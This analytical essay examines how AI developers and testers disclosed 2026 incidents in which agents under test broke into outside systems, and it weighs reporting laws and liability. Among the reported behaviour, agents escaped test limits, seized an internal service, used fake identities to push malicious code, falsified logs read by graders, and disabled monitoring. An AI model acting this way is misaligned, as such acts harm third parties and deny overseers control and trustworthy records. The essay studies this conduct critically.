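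Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. Although the whole company had been told, the breach stayed secret until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. No AI system misbehaved, so this was a conventional security breach and not a safety incident in the sense used here, but it is a clear case of a leading developer choosing not to make a problem public.

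### What came out in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. The company did not know which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, and they should have had no internet access.

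METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each found part of the evidence. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on the company's network on 19 July. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. By then Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI's role would probably have become known soon even if the company had said nothing.

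Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The search, which covered 141,006 test runs, began on 23 July. Anthropic identified the three incidents the next day and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. The first two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. In August it found a fourth case, from January, which it reported publicly on 9 September.

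On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, noticed unusual data transfers from a test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to press a software project to accept malicious code, but a human maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the activity. It also warned GitHub, the platform where the agents had been active, before publishing the report.

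The intrusions by Meta's and Google's models became public in August and September, and both companies confirmed them. Gemini's intrusions happened in May, four months before The Wall Street Journal reported them. It is unclear when Google learned of them, so it may have known without disclosing them for all, some or none of that time.

In another case, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported in October that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, but Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The agents did what their makers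 wanted, so this was another security breach, and Cathedral knew about it whether or not Anthropic disclosed it.

| Case | Event | Made public | Who found it | Who told whom | Left out at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise accident | 2 October 2023 | Dragging: 24 October 2023 | Cruise | Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account; the DMV told the public | The dragging |
| Hacker at OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI told staff and board; The New York Times told the public | Everything |
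| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face told the public; OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | Warning signs since May; accounts entered at four other services |
| Three Claude intrusions | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic told its test partner and the victims, then the public | How recklessly the models had behaved |
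| Fourth Claude intrusion | January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic told the victims and the public | The whole case, which the July search missed |
| AISI test | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | AISI | AISI told the authorities and GitHub, then the public | Whether the agents knew their targets were real, which AISI could not yet tell |
| Meta model | Unclear | August 2026 | Unclear | Meta confirmed it; CNN reported it | Unclear |
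| Gemini intrusions | May 2026 | September 2026 | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal told the public; Google confirmed it | Unclear |
| Anthropic's business systems | Unclear | October 2026 | Cathedral | Cathedral described it; Anthropic confirmed part | Disputed |

### Slow to notice, or slow to speak?

For six of these cases, there are enough dates to separate the time before discovery from the time after it.

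| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's dragging | Less than a day | 3 weeks |
| Hacker at OpenAI | Unclear | At least 14 months |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Three Claude intrusions | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| AISI test | 3 days | 7 days |

In the 2023 cases, the companies knew about the incidents but did not report them promptly. In the 2026 cases with known dates, the organisations published within days or weeks of discovery, and Anthropic's long delays occurred because it had not noticed the incidents. This suggests that the organisations were honest but that their monitoring was weaker. However, they supplied most of the discovery dates themselves, and a company can make itself look prompt by giving a later date than the true one.

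OpenAI's date, 20 July, is the most debatable. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating through a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They repaired it, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face by 11 July.

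OpenAI did not know that it had a victim outside the company until 20 July. But the agents' takeover of an internal service was already a safety incident, because they had escaped their intended limits, and OpenAI's security staff knew about the takeover 16 days before the company said anything in public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the unauthorised communication or see what it meant. If so, OpenAI resembled Yahoo, where the security team understood far more than the people who decided what to disclose. Outsiders are no better informed when knowledge fails to reach executives than when executives suppress it, though it is fairer to call the first incompetence than concealment.

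OpenAI's first announcement (2026) mentioned none of these warnings. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the policy researcher Helen Toner, who said the company should share far more so that others could learn from the attack. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also entered accounts at four other services, and that the "pre-release model" in its announcement was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points in OpenAI's update. The full account came on 26 August, although OpenAI had described some of the earlier events at a security conference that month.

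OpenAI had not yet discovered some of what it left out in July, perhaps including the four accounts. But it did know about the 5 July takeover, and could have added a sentence about it so that readers knew the attack came after a warning. The five-week wait for a full report is easier to defend, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Anthropic's experience shows that a fast answer can be wrong.

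In its July report, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently taken the real internet for part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluding that the models had been reckless. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and attributed the mistake to its wish to publish quickly.

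Anthropic described the incident too mildly at first, but it didn't hide the evidence for the harsher reading. Its July report quoted Mythos 5 reasoning that its planned attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and the company corrected its description within six weeks. Its comments on AISI's case also became harsher. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing. In October, the company called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It may be best to read a developer's first statement about an incident as the mildest version that the evidence allows.

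### How much developers miss

Some incidents were missed because of ordinary gaps in supervision. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built its tests knew that the tests were connected to the internet, and nobody was reading the logs as the tests ran. AISI caught its agents through general network security, because it had no monitoring designed for the tests. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack, but it had not applied them to the test. All three organisations had switched off some protections to measure what the models could do, so the tests most likely to produce an incident ran with fewer safeguards than ordinary use.

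A search of old logs can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant test runs, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff found those runs, including the fourth incident, in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

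The overlap calculation used earlier for published lists of incidents puts the total in Anthropic's records at four (3 × 4/3), assuming that the two searches make independent mistakes. They may not, because both relied on AI models and so might overlook an incident that AI models tend to misread. For example, when Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated.

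The records may also be wrong. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to change the logs of their own actions, because they expected a grader to read the logs. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified some part of the record, though only on a small scale. METR's investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

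A developer's own logs don't cover everything its models do, either. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, a much higher rate than in Anthropic's records, partly because AISI had let it use the internet. Anthropic learned of those runs from AISI. AISI has also been reviewing its past tests, and scanned about 40,000 transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

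Weak monitoring can protect a developer's reputation, because a developer can't be accused of hiding an incident it never noticed. Nothing suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI kept its monitoring weak for this reason, and all three have promised to strengthen it. But better monitoring will find more incidents, so a developer that improves its monitoring first may look more dangerous than its rivals for a while.

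### Outside investigators and their terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both invited METR in, which goes well beyond what Yahoo or Uber did. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to provide more complete data after METR had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for its experiments.

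OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. METR did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation or check the claims in its technical report. METR could therefore explain why the agents attacked, but not whether OpenAI should have noticed or spoken earlier. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account to judge that, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings.

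OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the basic terms of the engagement. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. In a footnote, it admitted that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. This affected some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

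The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including any training runs that encouraged the behaviour, and into whether the developer's fixes would work. METR expects full investigations to take weeks or months.

Anthropic's terms have become more generous. Its agreement with METR on the four intrusions covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, allows employees to share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems.

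METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much the terms of a review can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions, but they worked only from the internal version of the report.

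METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them against the redacted evidence.

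METR also concluded that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

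The public sentence was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the company thought the factor might already be above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

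A faster research programme isn't a safety incident, so this was not strictly under-reporting. But a company with an unusually open policy did drop an uncomfortable qualification from the public version of a document. Anthropic does deserve some credit for the discovery, because METR could compare the versions only after Anthropic shared the private one. A developer that never let outsiders read its internal reports could soften the public versions much more without anyone noticing.

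### Why did they disclose?

The simplest explanation for a developer disclosing an incident is that someone else was about to reveal it. That fits OpenAI's disclosure in July, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. Google confirmed its incident after a newspaper had found it. But the threat of exposure by outsiders doesn't explain why Anthropic searched its old logs, since the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing.

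Anthropic may still have expected the incidents to come out. After OpenAI's announcement, reporters and customers had reason to ask other developers whether their agents had done the same. The announcement also made disclosure less damaging, because OpenAI's agents had coordinated a large attack using previously unknown security flaws, while each Claude model had acted alone and used basic techniques. Anthropic made this comparison itself when it listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It was also less than four months from selling shares to the public, and an incident that buyers discovered after the sale would have been much more damaging.

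Legal duties probably explain some of the private warnings. Laws on data breaches and AI incidents mostly require a company to tell a regulator or the people affected, so they are a weaker reason to publish a long explanation of why a model misbehaved. A lawyer might well have advised against publishing one. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, and OpenAI's technical report lists the warnings its staff missed.

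Some observers suspected that these disclosures were advertising. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The suspicion fits OpenAI's announcement better than Anthropic's. OpenAI stressed the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" involved and, in the same post, encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Anthropic wrote that Claude had exploited weak passwords and found no complex flaws, which does little to advertise its hacking ability.

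Anthropic's September assessment may have helped its sales in another way. When the company simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Admitting that an old model behaved badly is less damaging when its replacement does better. But 30 percent is still a very bad figure to publish about a current product, and Anthropic warned that the newer models might behave differently outside a simulation.

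Developers that market themselves as safety-focused could be expected to disclose more. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that developers that disclose how they use models internally can earn more trust than those that reveal nothing. They add that openness may lead developers to adopt safer practices in order to look "best in class". But they concede that some internal uses of models could harm a developer's reputation if outsiders knew about them, and that publishing only summaries can't entirely remove that risk.

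The cases of 2026 give some support to the idea that a reputation for safety encourages disclosure. Anthropic, which has made safety central to its reputation, looked for incidents that nobody had complained about, released a transcript of the one that concerned it most and published a correction that made its models look worse. Google and Meta have told the public less about their cases. But four companies are a very small sample, and OpenAI's technical report was at least as detailed as anything from Anthropic. A company with a safety reputation to protect would also have a reason to soften a risk report, as Anthropic did.

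Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July partly because of what its editors chose to research, including local news in Kosovo. Counting each developer's published incidents therefore wouldn't settle which ones developers reported themselves and which others revealed.

Timing may explain these disclosures better than reputation does. The events at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took place between January and July, but all of them became public between 16 July and the middle of September. One discovery seems to have prompted the other developers to search for incidents of their own, or reporters to ask about them. METR also searched, although it sells no models. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems, which it considered near misses, and reported that an initial scan of its tests had found no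 agents hacking outsiders. A developer whose search finds nothing could also publish that result, along with how many runs it checked and how. Customers would then have some way to tell a clean record from one that nobody has examined.

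## Do reporting laws and liability outweigh the reasons to stay silent?

Most of what developers disclosed publicly about their incidents in 2026 was voluntary. Some governments now require them to report the worst incidents to an authority, and securities law penalizes companies for withholding certain information from investors. A legal duty can give a developer more reason to report by making concealed incidents more likely to be discovered, increasing the penalty for concealment, or reducing the harm the developer suffers from disclosure. Lawmakers have relied mainly on fines, which have the least effect.

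### What developers must report in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, though the state can fine only those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

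New York's RAISE Act, which is similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature first set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has also passed an incident-reporting law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

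The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Act has separate rules for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

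| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police for imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office may share reports with other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million |
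| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | European AI Office | Authorities must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or later) | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Authorities must protect confidential information | For most breaches, the same as above |

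No official count of reports seems to be public yet. California must publish its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and New York's first is due a year later.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's law

The California and New York laws set a very high threshold for reporting. A developer that loses control of a model, or whose model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stolen, has to report it only if somebody dies or is injured. Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. They have to report an incident that causes no harm only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

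When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The earlier example, in which an agent copied a medical supplier's files, would almost certainly fall below it too. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, that would have required reports within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, thinks the veto was a mistake.

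The EU's rules reached further in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable, and OpenAI told the AI Office about it. But the article warns that the rules may not cover future incidents. One likely gap is that the Act's duties apply only to models on the European market. A research prototype that a developer never plans to release could be exempt, although prototypes may be the models most likely to escape from a test.

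### How much difference the fines make

In the earlier illustration, a developer worth $1.75 trillion loses 0.7 percent of its value if it discloses an incident and 3.6 percent if outsiders reveal one it hid. Hiding the incident therefore has a lower expected loss if the probability of discovery is below 19.4 percent. The table adds the legal fines, and the European fine assumes yearly sales of $50 billion.

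| Maximum fine | Share of the developer's value | Break-even discovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.4% |
| California, $1 million | 0.00006% | 19.4% |
| New York, repeat violation, $3 million | 0.0002% | 19.4% |
| EU, $1.5 billion | 0.09% | 19.0% |

Even for a developer worth only $10 billion, California's fine reduces the break-even by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Breaking a reporting law may cost a company much more than the fine, because customers and governments would learn that it had ignored a legal duty. If that raised the loss after discovery from 3.6 to 5 percent, the break-even would drop to 14 percent. A legal duty also gives employees who want to report an incident a strong argument against colleagues who don't.

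Confidentiality could have a much larger effect. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public can't obtain SB 53 incident reports through records requests, and that even the governor and legislators may receive redacted copies. Suppose one confidential report in ten leaks, and a developer loses only 0.7 percent if an incident it has already reported to the state becomes public. Hiding the incident from the state would then pay only if the probability of discovery were below about 2 percent.

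The drawback of that candour is that customers and the people harmed may learn nothing. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers also can't be sure that a report won't be used against them. New York's office may pass reports to the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, whereas pilots can confide in NASA because it has no power to punish them.

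### Silence and half-truths

American securities law punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors alleged that a company had failed to warn them about a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, although one of its subsidiaries stored large amounts of high-sulphur fuel. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main rule against securities fraud, even if SEC rules required the company to disclose the information. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents he had dessert.

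A listed company that says as little as possible about AI incidents, as a cautious lawyer might advise, can still be sued. It has to describe its main risks every year, and it can mislead investors by describing a past event as a mere possibility. Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let shareholders sue over that warning. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on it, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. Some courts elsewhere have been more forgiving of risk warnings.

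The Facebook decision matters a great deal for AI because most leading American developers are headquartered in California. It may well explain why Anthropic told investors that people had already got around its safeguards, not just that they might.

The penalties have been modest for the largest companies. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million over the same warnings, or about 0.02 percent of its market value. In 2024 Unisys, a much smaller technology company, paid $4 million, perhaps 1 percent of its value, for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions.

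Anthropic's legal exposure grew when it went public in November 2026. Securities fraud law already covered its private share sales, but it must now also file regular reports certified by its chief executive and finance chief. Shareholders who sue over a misleading statement can usually rely on a presumption that the market price reflected it, so they don't each have to prove that they read it, which makes class actions much easier to bring.

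Section 11 of the Securities Act sets a stricter rule for Anthropic's prospectus. Investors can sue if the company leaves out a material fact it was required to state, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. The protection for silence in *Macquarie* doesn't apply to these claims.

However, Section 11 damages can't exceed the offer price minus what the shares are worth later. Suppose Anthropic's shares trade at $120, above the $83 offer price, and news of a hidden incident cuts them by 20 percent to $96. Investors could recover nothing under Section 11 because the shares would still be worth more than $83. If the shares had been trading at $85, the same percentage fall would have taken them to $68, and investors could claim up to $15 a share. The threat is therefore weakest when the share price is well above the offer price. Someone who bought at $120 would have to sue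 for fraud and prove that Anthropic misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older and more general laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

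The complaint also contains the closest thing to direct evidence that a leading developer knows of many more incidents than it has published. According to the attorney general, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

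These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit, and "lost control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website to an attack on a hospital. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been open since the attack and had published detailed technical and independent reports. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI also objected that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem at every major lab.

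California wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices at issue. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. But if a court counted every misleading communication to a customer separately, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

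The suit could discourage developers from hiding incidents. OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 to an office that can issue subpoenas, which suggests that an investigation can reveal incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover. If courts punish OpenAI for withholding the details, other developers will have more reason to cooperate.

It could also discourage them from publishing. Boone reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report the company published a month later. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that such reports mainly give prosecutors evidence. The state could reduce that effect by seeking lower penalties for companies that report incidents before anyone asks, as federal prosecutors did for Uber.

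### Does mandatory disclosure change how companies behave?

The best evidence comes from mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law, required listed companies that own mines to include their safety records in their financial reports. The same records were already available on a government website, so the law changed only where the information appeared. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to this requirement with other mines.

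Safety citations, which inspectors issue when they find a violation, fell by 11 percent at the affected mines relative to the others. Injuries fell by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the mines worked a little more slowly to improve safety. Because the mines report injuries themselves, part of the decline in injuries could be under-reporting. But they can't leave out citations, which fell by a similar amount.

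This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI incidents disclosed in securities filings, where companies rarely mention them. It is weaker evidence about hidden incidents, because government inspectors regularly visit American mines and record what they find, while nobody outside an AI developer routinely inspects its tests.

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule is closer in subject. It requires listed companies to report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days and to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. The four days start when the company decides that the attack is material, not when it discovers the attack, though it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it doesn't clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's network.

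Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the annual cybersecurity descriptions in the 2024 reports of 3,440 companies. According to the University of Vaasa's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity*, companies wrote new material instead of just moving old warnings, but share prices did not respond systematically and analysts did not discuss cybersecurity more. The quality of a company's description was also unrelated to whether it had been attacked before. Experts interviewed for the study thought the main benefit was internal, because companies had to document who was responsible for what and senior managers saw the risks more clearly.

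That benefit could matter for AI developers, since a rule requiring that information reach senior managers might have helped at both OpenAI and Yahoo. But the study did not examine the four-day incident reports, so it can't show how investors respond to news of an actual attack.

The two results may differ because of what the companies had to publish. Mine owners had to publish numbers based on inspectors' findings, which investors could compare with those of other mines. The cyber rule requires descriptions of committees and procedures, which a careless company can write almost as well as a careful one. A rule for AI would probably do more if it required incident counts based on a fixed definition rather than another description of how seriously the board takes safety.

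### An AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding an AI item to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cyberattacks, and an AI section to the annual report. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Two thirds of those they could classify were positive in tone. Most concerned commercial deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety.

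Under the new item, a company would have to report an AI failure only if it had a material effect on the company's business. Strauss and colleagues give the examples of a model that misprices loans and an error that forces a company to compensate many customers. They prefer this test to thresholds based on a model's capabilities because investors and courts already understand materiality.

That test is the proposal's main weakness for safety incidents, because a large developer could omit its settlement with the medical supplier as too small. The new item would work better for harm to customers, which the market already punishes, than for harm to outsiders, which it mostly ignores. It also wouldn't apply to OpenAI while the company stays private. Strauss and colleagues therefore want Congress to undo the 2012 changes that made it easier for large companies to avoid public reporting.

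Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, prefers to rely on existing materiality rules. On this view, those rules already cover AI incidents, and a special disclosure item for each new technology would add cost and clutter. The argument is reasonable as far as investors are concerned, but companies decide for themselves what is material, and a dedicated item would at least make them consider materiality after every serious incident. If the SEC's job is to protect investors, though, it is probably the wrong agency to protect a medical supplier.

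### Wider reporting duties

Two days after the attorney general sued OpenAI, the governor's office published recommendations from state officials and outside experts to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order a dangerous model shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

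Adding near misses and unauthorised access to the list of reportable incidents would help more than raising the fine, because developers can't be fined for staying silent about incidents they have no duty to report. But a broad definition could overwhelm the state with trivial reports. A sensible compromise might be to require a detailed report within days of any intrusion into a third party's systems, and a quarterly count of all smaller incidents.

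OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Without such a requirement, a duty to report rewards developers that don't look for incidents, because they have to report only what they know about. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would find the safeguards harder to afford. Better reporting and an advantage over rivals are both plausible motives, and the rule could be a good one whichever is stronger.

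### Whistle-blowers, evaluators and insurers

Protecting whistle-blowers directly raises the probability of discovery. If 15 people know about an incident and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is 14 percent. If better protection doubles each person's chance to 2 percent, the total rises to 26 percent, above the 19.4 percent break-even. The fines in the table all have a much smaller effect.

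SB 53 protects whistle-blowers, but late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the medical supplier's files in a log may have to rely on California's general whistle-blower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and keeping quiet about an incident that isn't reportable may not be illegal. For listed companies, the SEC pays whistle-blowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million, but only if the company broke securities law.

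Outside evaluators could raise the probability of discovery further. Suppose an evaluator reads a random fifth of a developer's test logs each year and must report any incident it finds. If it recognises every incident it sees, each hidden incident has at least a 20 percent chance of discovery, just above the break-even. But the evaluator will miss some incidents, the logs may be incomplete, and a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator may pick a lenient one. California has begun to address that last problem with two bills Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

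Insurers also have a financial reason to find out about incidents, since they pay for the next one. But an insurer that raises its price after every reported near miss will hear about fewer of them, just as drivers pay for small dents themselves to keep a no-claims discount. The insurer could avoid this by reading the developer's logs, or by basing the price on how well the developer monitors its models rather than how many incidents it reports. Either approach works only if insurers are willing to offer cover, and several have been trying to exclude AI claims.
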